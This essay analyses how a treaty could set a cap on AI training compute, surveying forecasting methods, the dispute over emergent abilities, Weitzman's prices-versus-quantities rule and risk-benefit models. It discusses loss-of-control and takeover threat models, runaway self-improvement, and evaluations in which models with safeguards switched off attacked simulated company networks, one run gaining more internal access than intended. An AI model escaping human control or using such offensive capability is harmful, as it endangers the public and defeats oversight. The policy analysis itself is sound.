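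Astral Codex Ten seems too quick to declare the short-horizon hypothesis dead on the grounds that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model gets in training, and she thought that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer tasks. Today's models learned mostly by predicting the next token, and they can do work that takes people hours. If anything, this is evidence for the hypothesis, although developers also reward models in post-training for completing longer tasks.

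### The argument from indistinguishability

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) presents a way to estimate this compute without relying on comparisons with the human brain. Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that if an expert cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists. They used a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach that point. Epoch AI, where they worked, calls this the direct approach.

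How quickly an ideal judge could recognize a model's text depends on how far the model's loss is above the minimum set by the unpredictability of text. If the gap were 0.1 (an invented figure), each token would shift the judge's log-odds by 0.1 on average. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes a shift of about 2.2, or roughly 20 tokens. Human judges are slower, by a factor of about 53 according to a poll of Epoch's staff, so a person would need around 1,100 tokens. An average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, so the gap would have to shrink about fivefold before the model could write a whole paper without a person detecting it.

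In the scaling law they used, excess loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15, so reducing it fivefold takes more than four orders of magnitude more compute. The small exponent also magnifies errors in the inputs, so a tenfold error in either the slowdown factor or the required text length changes the compute estimate by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The middle 70% of the staff's distribution for the slowdown factor ran from about 10 to 290, and that range alone changes the estimate by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

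In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett gave a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a hard upper bound of 10^40. He wrote that the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting. The report proposed ways to test it, such as having volunteers read text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure whether a machine had written it. Barnett and his colleague had not yet run any of these tests.

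The argument gives an upper bound on the compute required, because a model can be very good at a task without doing it the way people do. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves that no human would make. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is meant to turn this bound into an estimate. It moves the whole distribution towards 10^25, about the size of the largest run when Epoch built the model, by reducing each value's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, to 5/7 of what it was. An estimate of 10^32 therefore becomes 10^30. The 5/7 is a judgement. With this adjustment, and with projections of spending and algorithmic progress, the model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* found that plausible changes to the two guessed inputs moved the median decades later, and noted that Epoch's attempt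 to replicate the scaling law had turned up inconsistencies in the published data.

An upper bound on the compute a dangerous system would take is little help in choosing a cap. It can show that some enormous training run would probably be enough, but a cap has to stay below the smallest run that might be enough. The true requirement has probably also moved further below the bound since 2023, because of gains from post-training and reasoning that don't show up in a model's loss.

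### Extrapolating benchmarks and task lengths

A third method extends measured trends in ability, without reference to transformative AI. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted general measures of ability, such as ratings from head-to-head comparisons, from a model's pre-training compute and release date. The fits accounted for more than 91% of the variation (R² above 0.91). But the compute figures left out post-training and run-time compute. Compute and general ability have also both risen steadily over time, so the close fit is weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving.

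Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, address this with a model of where the progress comes from. They use METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. They assume that time horizons and training compute each grow at a constant rate. Compute then contributes directly, through larger runs, and indirectly, by allowing the experiments that produce better algorithms. At fixed algorithms, the effect of compute is:

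response of horizon to compute = (growth rate of horizon) ÷ (growth rate of compute × (1 + λ/β))

Here λ/β measures how much algorithms improve as compute for research grows. If each year the horizon grows eightfold (three doublings) and compute grows fourfold (two doublings), and λ/β is 1, then the response is 3 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.75. Ten times as much compute would then lengthen the horizon by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6.

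To turn this into a danger onset, someone has to decide which horizon is dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasting group AI Futures guessed that AI systems would begin seriously improving themselves at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. If that means 120 to 520 working hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP gave a horizon of 16 hours, the onset would lie between about 1.5 × 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. If λ/β were 0, so that compute accounted for all progress, it would lie between 4 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The run size, growth rates and λ/β are invented, but the calculation shows how much the onset depends on λ/β, which nobody observes directly.

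The method's main advantage is that it starts from current systems, so it doesn't have to extrapolate across twenty orders of magnitude. Its main weakness is that the dangerous horizon is hard to choose, because METR tests models on tasks that are tidier than real work. Astral Codex Ten warns that a horizon of weeks in real life might correspond to a very different number on METR's scale.

### Asking experts

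The simplest method is to ask experts for a probability distribution. Each expert should name a dangerous capability and the year whose algorithms they are assuming, then give the FLOP levels at which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the capability would first appear with less compute. Averaging the experts' probabilities at each FLOP level gives the group's distribution.

Few people seem to have estimated the compute requirement itself by asking people for their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, with questions on related quantities. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* matches the tournament's questions on spending and algorithmic progress to Epoch's inputs, and Hadshar made a similar comparison with Cotra's model. The slowdown factor and text length in the direct approach did come from a poll of Epoch's own staff. The 80% interval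 for the text length ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which translates into about 13 orders of magnitude of compute.

Experts have never had feedback on their estimates, because nobody has yet observed the point where danger begins. They have also read the same reports, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Expert judgement is most useful for deciding how much weight to give the other methods.

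### Combining the estimates

Suppose one method puts the onset at 10^27 and another puts it at 10^31, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and both seem equally credible. Averaging the medians gives 10^29, and a distribution of the same width around that leaves about a 0.1% chance that the onset is below 10^26. But if one of the methods is right and nobody knows which, the correct step is to average the probabilities. The first method gives a 16% chance below 10^26 and the second gives almost none, so the combined chance is 8%, about sixty times as high. (All these figures are invented.)

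The median estimate matters less for setting a cap than for forecasting dates. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them hardly changes her forecast. They don't cancel out for a cap, because a chance that danger begins at 10^41 FLOP does not offset a chance that it begins at 10^26.

Cotra also reserved 10% probability for every hypothesis being too low, but none for every hypothesis being too high. That was reasonable for her purpose, but someone setting a cap would do better to reserve some probability for danger beginning at less compute than any estimation method predicts, for instance because of a new training method. Estimation methods that share data or authors shouldn't count as independent evidence, since that would make the distribution too narrow.

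### A worked distribution

Later sections use one example distribution for the danger onset, a lognormal with a median of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. These figures are invented to show the method, though the median happens to be close to Cotra's short-horizon estimate after six years of threefold progress.

The base-10 logarithm of 5 × 10^26 is 26.70, which is 1.30 orders of magnitude, or 0.87 standard deviations, below the median. Under a normal distribution, the chance that the onset lies below that point is about 19%. This would be the chance of crossing the onset if a cap were set at 5 × 10^26 and somebody trained a model right up to it.

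The table gives the same calculation for other caps. The third column uses twice the standard deviation, and the last column shows the results two years later if algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Cap | Chance that the onset is lower | With a standard deviation of 3 | After two years of threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.4% | 9% | 2% |
| 10^25 | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| 10^26 | 9% | 25% | 24% |
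| 5 × 10^26 | 19% | 33% | 41% |
| 10^27 | 25% | 37% | 49% |

Doubling the standard deviation leaves the median at 10^28 but raises the chance that danger begins below a cap of 10^25 from 2% to 16%. Two people could therefore agree on the most likely onset and still disagree about whether that cap is safe. The standard deviation deserves at least as much attention as the median, and forecasters tend to make it too small. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, criticized Cotra's model for this because it used single values for algorithmic progress and for the rate at which compute gets cheaper.

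### Keeping the estimate tied to a date

Every onset estimate should include the year of the algorithms it assumes. For each year since then, the estimate falls by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly improvement in algorithms, which is 0.48 orders of magnitude for threefold progress and one for tenfold. In the running example, two years of threefold progress lower the median from 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^27, which raises the chance that danger begins below the 5 × 10^26 cap from 19% to 41%. With tenfold progress, the median would fall to 10^26 and the chance would rise to 68%.

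The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, so the distribution of compute a dangerous system might need should widen over time as well as shift lower. The rate also depends on the capability, because algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. A rate measured on general benchmarks may therefore be wrong for the ability that makes a system dangerous.

Peter Barnett (not the Barnett of the direct approach) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow this decline much, even though researchers need compute to test new methods. His *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Unless a treaty also restricts research, as MIRI proposes, the estimate of how much compute a dangerous system would take will need regular updating.

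### Is the estimate worth making?

MIRI doubts that anyone can make a useful estimate today. To predict real abilities from loss, a forecaster needs either something like the indistinguishability argument or a benchmark that reflects real-world abilities, which is notoriously hard to build. Scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This uncertainty is one of its reasons for proposing a cap far below the compute used to train the largest existing models.

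MIRI is right that no method can locate the compute threshold where danger begins. Published central estimates span more than ten orders of magnitude, and the choice of inputs can move any of them by several. But MIRI also says that adopting its cap would be a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms available when the treaty begins. That is a claim about the lower tail of the distribution of possible thresholds, and anyone who picks a cap makes such a claim, whether or not they put a number on it. Uncertainty about the threshold supports a low cap but doesn't determine whether 10^23 or 10^25 would be better. MIRI settles that by comparison with existing models, which it believes are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

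In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts most criticisms of Cotra's method but still finds it useful for setting bounds. Someone who spread their belief evenly over twenty orders of magnitude would put 5% on each, or 10% on each if there were ten, so they could not also be 99% sure that the next order of magnitude above today's largest runs is safe. That much confidence requires specific evidence about that range, and Cotra's 2020 distribution was the only published one that seemed to provide it. After six years of threefold annual progress, most of her lifetime hypothesis and part of her short-horizon hypothesis fall below 10^27, so the chance that a run of that size would be enough has risen from a few per cent to something like one in ten.

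A fixed cap also gets riskier every year that algorithms improve, whatever the distribution or the rate of progress. The exact percentages are much less reliable than that conclusion. In the running example, a cap of 10^25 carries a 2% or a 16% risk depending on the standard deviation, which nobody can measure. A decision that would be different at 2% than at 16% shouldn't rest on the estimate alone.

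MIRI expects solid predictions of how much compute a dangerous system would take to become possible if an agreement halts progress on algorithms and data, because the scaling laws would then describe a stable situation. The estimate may therefore be least reliable when negotiators first need it and improve after the cap takes effect.

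## Whether danger starts at a point or rises with scale

The worked distribution assumes that danger is a step, meaning that runs below a particular level of compute are harmless and a run above it could be catastrophic. The alternative is a slope, where no level is safe and expected harm (the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, added up) rises with compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then carry more expected harm than a run of 10^25. With a slope, the regulator has to decide how much harm to accept instead of looking for the level where danger begins, and a tax might even work better than a cap.

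### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known evidence that danger starts at a point comes from abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper plots published scores from model families such as GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM against training FLOP. On many tasks, scores stayed close to random guessing while training FLOP grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose well above it.

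GPT-3 began to get short sums right at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design might be the cause, but PaLM did better than chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the design change they had suggested.

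However, the same ability could appear at different levels of compute. LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP to do the sums that GPT-3 managed with a fifth as much, and Wei and colleagues expected that better data could lower the compute required. The tested models were also far apart in scale. PaLM failed the word test at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and passed it at roughly ten times that, so its performance could have jumped somewhere in between or risen steadily.

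Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the score is 1 only if the whole answer is right. Then, treating the tokens as independent:

chance of a correct answer = p^L

If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 60% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting a five-token answer entirely right goes from 8% to 33% to 77%. A score that counts only fully correct answers can therefore seem to jump even though the underlying skill improves smoothly.

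"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Four models of the GPT-3 family showed such a jump on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition when each whole answer was marked right or wrong. Counting the wrong tokens instead showed a smooth improvement. Under the strict marking but with many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. Of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

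Later work has not settled whether abilities appear suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on two large exam-style benchmarks, using one strict and two continuous scores. All three scores improved only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level, so changing the score did not remove the threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition from different random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. By contrast, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a mixture of memorised material, knowledge of language and learning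 from examples in the prompt. A survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

The small-model results are weak evidence about runs a billion times larger. But if the clusters also occur at that scale, two runs that use the same number of FLOPs could produce models that differ in whether they have a given ability, and one harmless run would not show that the next run of that size is safe.

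### Smooth abilities with sharp consequences

Suppose Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right. A regulator still can't conclude that danger rises smoothly, because some tasks in the real world are all-or-nothing. Someone breaking into a network to steal research gets nothing for completing every step but the last. The formula p^L then describes the attack itself, with L as the number of steps. For an attack with 32 steps, all equally hard and independent, it gives:

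| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests them on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. So an average gain of six steps raised the completion rate from zero to 30%.

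The steps are not equally hard. If they were, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would average about 18 steps, so Mythos Preview's failures probably came later, at a few hard points. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 also stalled. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stopped, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from a missing cyber skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan. If one missing skill is the obstacle, acquiring it could let a model complete many more steps at once.

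AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the cyber range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain part of the improvement on The Last Ones. AISI also estimates time horizons like METR's, but for cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. Its estimate of the doubling time had already fallen from 8 months to 4.7 when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends. AISI did not know whether this was a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. Both models also succeeded on almost all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them well.

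AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. The range took five months to build, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

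The improvement between the same generations of models looks much less like a sudden jump on a broader test. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%). Both results can be true because each network or system has its own level of difficulty, and a model that improves steadily will pass those levels one after another. The harm to any one victim may therefore arrive suddenly while the total harm climbs gradually, unless many victims share the same weakness.

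These tests are limited evidence about danger. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The tests are even weaker evidence about a compute cap, because AISI compares models rather than FLOP totals, so the results don't show how much training compute separated failure from success. That gap may sometimes be small, since AISI describes the newer version of Mythos Preview as a later iteration of the same model.

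If an AI system can improve itself, a small, smooth rise in its research ability could make the difference between a useful tool and a runaway process. Suppose one round of improvement makes the system better at AI research, so that the second round is r times as large as the first, the third is r times as large as the second, and so on. If r is below 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − r) times the first round, or twice as large when r is 0.5, ten times when r is 0.9 and a hundred times when r is 0.99. If r is 1 or above, the rounds never shrink and the total grows without limit.

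This is a simple model, and r would probably fall as the easy improvements ran out. r would also depend on how much compute the system had for experiments, which a limit on single training runs would not control. Still, the model is the main theoretical reason to take the possibility of a sudden jump in danger seriously, even if every measured ability rises smoothly.

### Where each picture puts the cap

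If danger began at a known step in training compute, the best cap would be just below it, almost regardless of whether an extra order of magnitude was worth $1 billion or $100 billion. When nobody knows where the step is, expected harm is the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the step lies below the cap. That chance rises gradually with the cap, in the running example from 0.4% at 10^24 FLOP to 25% at 10^27, so expected harm also rises gradually even though the danger starts at a single point. The best cap is then where the hazard rate equals the loss ratio, as the next section explains.

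For a true slope, a simple model assumes that expected harm grows tenfold with each order of magnitude. Let h be the expected harm from permitting runs up to some reference level, b the value of permitting one more order of magnitude, and x the number of orders by which the cap exceeds the reference level. The net benefit is

b × x − h × 10^x

Raising the cap is worthwhile as long as the next small increase adds more value than harm. The two are equal when b = h × ln 10 × 10^x, where ln 10 is about 2.3, so the best cap lies at

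x = log10(b / (h ln 10))

Suppose expected harm at a reference level of 10^25 FLOP (h) is $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in compute brings a benefit (b) of $100 billion. All three figures are invented. The best cap is then b / (h ln 10), or about 43, times the reference level. That is about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.64 orders of magnitude above the reference level, and expected harm there is $43 billion. If h were ten times larger, the best cap would be ten times lower. If b were less than 2.3 times h, the best cap would be below the reference level. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the best cap falls by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, as does the danger onset.

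The growth rate of harm matters at least as much as h and b. The table keeps h and b the same and changes only the factor by which harm grows.

| Growth in expected harm per order of magnitude | Best cap |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 10^29.1 FLOP |
| 10 times | 10^26.6 FLOP |
| 100 times | 10^25.7 FLOP |
| 1,000 times | 10^25.4 FLOP |

As the slope gets steeper, it approaches a step at 10^25, and the best cap falls towards that level. If harm only triples with each tenfold increase in compute, the best cap would be so high that no one could currently afford to exceed it. So two people can agree on the harm at 10^25 and still disagree about the cap by more than three orders of magnitude, because one believes the slope is gentle and the other believes it is steep.

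The formula also assumes that each additional order of magnitude of compute adds the same value. If value grew tenfold per order, as harm does, no intermediate cap would be best. Either value would exceed harm at every scale and there should be no cap, or harm would exceed value at every scale and the ban should be total.

If danger starts at a certain point, a safe run at 10^26 FLOP shows that the point is higher than that for the methods used, provided nobody has missed a hidden ability. If danger rises with scale, a safe run shows very little, because even if each run had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten runs in a row would all be safe 82% of the time.

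### When a tax would do better than a cap

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares limiting an activity with charging for it. With perfect information the two are equivalent, because every limit has a price that leads to the same result. They differ when the regulator is unsure what a restriction will cost. A fixed limit makes the quantity certain and leaves the cost uncertain, while a price does the reverse. In one of Weitzman's examples, a rescue operation needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering that number is better than offering a price for flights, which might attract too few planes and lead to disaster.

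He derived a formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity limit:

advantage of price = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2 C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of restriction. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the restriction tightens, and it is positive. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because marginal benefit falls. A limit is better than a price exactly when marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises. If C″ and σ² are both 1, the limit has an advantage of 1.5 when B″ is −4, and the price has an advantage of 0.375 when B″ is −0.25.

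The benefit of restricting training compute is the harm prevented, and the cost is the value of the runs forbidden. Instead of setting a cap, a regulator could tax each FLOP. If harm grows tenfold with each order of magnitude of compute, it is proportional to FLOP, and in the worked case every 10^26 FLOP adds $10 billion of harm. A developer taxed at that rate, and receiving the full $100 billion of value from each order of magnitude, would stop at 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also the best level for a cap. If the regulator had guessed wrong and each order of magnitude was really worth $200 billion, the taxed developer would go to 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which would then be the right size, while a cap at 4.3 × 10^26 would waste about $17 billion. The tax works better here because it lets the developer use information that the regulator lacks.

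In this model, the value of one more FLOP falls tenfold with each order of magnitude of training compute. By Weitzman's rule, a cap does better than a price only if the harm from one more FLOP rises more than tenfold per order of magnitude, which means total harm grows more than a hundredfold. A sudden jump in harm at a known level of compute easily meets that condition. Weitzman's own examples of sharp thresholds include the level of offence that just overcomes a given defence, which is close to what AISI's ranges measure.

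A step in harm at an unknown level of compute does not meet Weitzman's condition for preferring a cap to a tax. In the running example, expected harm grows about sixfold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP but less than threefold between 10^26 and 10^27. Taken at face value, Weitzman's rule would then favour a tax, which counts against the usual argument that a cap is needed because nobody knows where danger begins. There are several reasons not to take the rule at face value.

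Weitzman's formula is an approximation for fairly small errors, but a regulator could misjudge the value of compute by a factor of ten. He thought that planners who are unsure of the cost and benefit curves would often prefer a quantity limit, the more conservative choice, because it is better at avoiding very bad mistakes. His main formula also assumes that errors about cost and benefit are unrelated. For AI they are probably linked, because a discovery that makes large runs more useful is likely to make them more dangerous too. Developers facing a fixed tax would then train larger models just when doing so was more dangerous, and Weitzman shows that this kind of link favours a limit.

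The case for a price rather than a quantity limit is strongest for problems like climate change. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. Warming depends on the gas accumulated over many years, so a little extra in one year does little additional harm, and a regulator can correct the price later. But a single training run might do irreversible harm before a regulator could raise a tax on compute.

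The number of developers also affects the choice between a tax and a cap. Weitzman found that the case for prices over quantity limits grows stronger when many independent producers contribute to the same total, partly because a price shifts production towards whoever can do it most cheaply. But if the danger comes from the most capable model, the size of the largest run matters more than the total. Under a tax, the developer who valued compute most would do the largest run, and the more developers there were, the larger that run would probably be. Tradable FLOP allowances would have the same weakness unless the rules also limited the size of a single run.

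## Weighing a cap set too low against one set too high

A training-compute cap set above the level where danger begins may let someone legally train a system that nobody can control, while a cap set far below that level rules out runs that would have done no harm. Most people who propose a cap think that setting it too high is the worse mistake. The best cap can shift by several orders of magnitude depending on how much worse it is.

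### The losses on each side

A cap that is too high permits a catastrophe, which in the worst case means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Everyone bears that loss, including people in countries that never signed the agreement, so the developer who takes the risk bears only a small part of it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that either ignores some of the harm to others or collects more than its share of the gains. Such a firm tends to scale a technology up further than society would want, so the size of the training runs companies choose is poor evidence of where the cap belongs.

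A cap set too high is also hard to correct. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, no regulator can recall every copy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, from state hazard, the danger that builds up each month a model is in use. Lowering the cap later stops new step hazard, but the state hazard from existing models continues.

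The losses from a low cap are more varied and fall on different people.

| Loss from a cap set too low | Who bears most of it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advances come later or never | old and sick people, who may not live to see them | exemptions for medical models |
| Slower economic growth | poor people, for whom extra income matters most | continued use and wider adoption of existing models |
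| Weaker defences against attacks that use AI | anyone a rule-breaker attacks with a stronger model | access for defenders to the best existing models |
| More pressure to cheat or to leave the agreement | states that comply | better detection and penalties |
| Research effort moves to post-training and run-time compute, which the cap may not count | regulators, and the public if danger arrives that way | separate limits on post-training and computing speed |

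MIRI accepts that a low cap would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", but its treaty would reduce the loss. People could keep using models trained before the agreement, even those above 10^24 FLOP, and could post-train them up to a separate limit. MIRI also invites exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Under a low cap, people would therefore lose only the value that larger new models would add, which is much less than the value of AI as a whole.

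### Estimates of how much risk the benefits justify

The economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

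where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. If AI brings growth of 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 10% ÷ 6, or 1.7% a year.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, a society whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk would be one in three. At 2% a year, the same society should stop immediately. Jones says both risk figures are made up.

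His second model treats extinction as a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Risk aversion here means how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
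| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk are the same kind of benefit. So the case against a low cap rests more on medicine than on economic growth. Jones points out that his models treat a 10% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table shows.

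Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy if the chance x of it killing everyone is below about 97%, the point at which (1 − x) × 1,400 = 40. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

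That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom's best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after (1/40 and 1/1,400). If p is 50% and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If safety work halves the risk every year, it is 3.9 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that the formula recommends launching immediately.

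Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Leaving out future generations matters a great deal, because they would lose everything to extinction and very little to a delay. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its viewpoint all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

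The discount rate can be just as decisive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that someone who discounts the future may prefer fast growth now even if extinction later is certain. At the cautious end, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

Gan estimates the cost of slowing down without putting a value on catastrophe. Gan's model follows one leading company from the automation of software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the company does safety research first and then follows the same development path up to a year late, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Dividing that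 13% loss by the 67-point reduction in risk shows that the delay is worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than about 19% of the five-year value. If the full-speed risk were only 1% and fell in the same proportion, a catastrophe would have to cost about 15 times the five-year value. Extinction would probably cost more than that too, although the result depends on safety research being about as productive as Gan assumes.

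These models deal with whether or how fast to develop advanced AI, not with a training-compute cap. Someone setting a cap needs to know the value of one more order of magnitude of compute, which Jones's simple model can roughly convert into a loss ratio. If another order of magnitude permanently raised everyone's consumption by 6%, its value divided by the loss from extinction would be 0.06 ÷ 6, a loss ratio of 0.01. A loss ratio of 0.001 corresponds to a rise of 0.6%. A loss ratio of 0.1 would take a rise of about 150%, allowing for the falling value of extra money at a risk aversion of 2. At that risk aversion, no gain in consumption could bring the loss ratio above about 0.17, so a higher ratio would require another kind of benefit, such as longer lives.

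### The case that a low cap is itself dangerous

The harms of a low cap discussed so far are lost money and lost years of life. Bostrom supplies much of the argument that a low cap would also raise the risk of catastrophe. He expects safety research to go fairly slowly while researchers can study only weaker systems, and much faster once they have a very capable one to test. If so, the best time to pause would be after someone has built such a system but before anyone deploys it widely. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would pause development earlier, when a year of delay improves safety much less.

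Under a cap set too low, chips and algorithms would continue to improve. Suppose a treaty holds runs at 10^24 FLOP for five years while algorithms improve threefold a year, and then it collapses and companies go straight to 5 × 10^26. In the running example (whose figures are invented), a run of that size has a 19% chance of crossing the danger onset today and would have a 77% chance after five years of algorithmic progress. Society would also have had no practice with the models in between. The treaty might well collapse, because the further the cap is below what companies could build, the more a government gains by cheating. Bostrom adds that work may move to less scrupulous developers, that an exemption for national security could push it into the military, and that a pause that seems pointless could make people unwilling to accept a later one.

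Pausing at the last moment requires someone to recognise that moment, and MIRI fears that by then it would be too late to contain the model. Bostrom's pause assumes that researchers can safely keep and study a model that advanced. Anyone who doubts this has a strong reason to stop earlier, even if research goes more slowly with weaker models.

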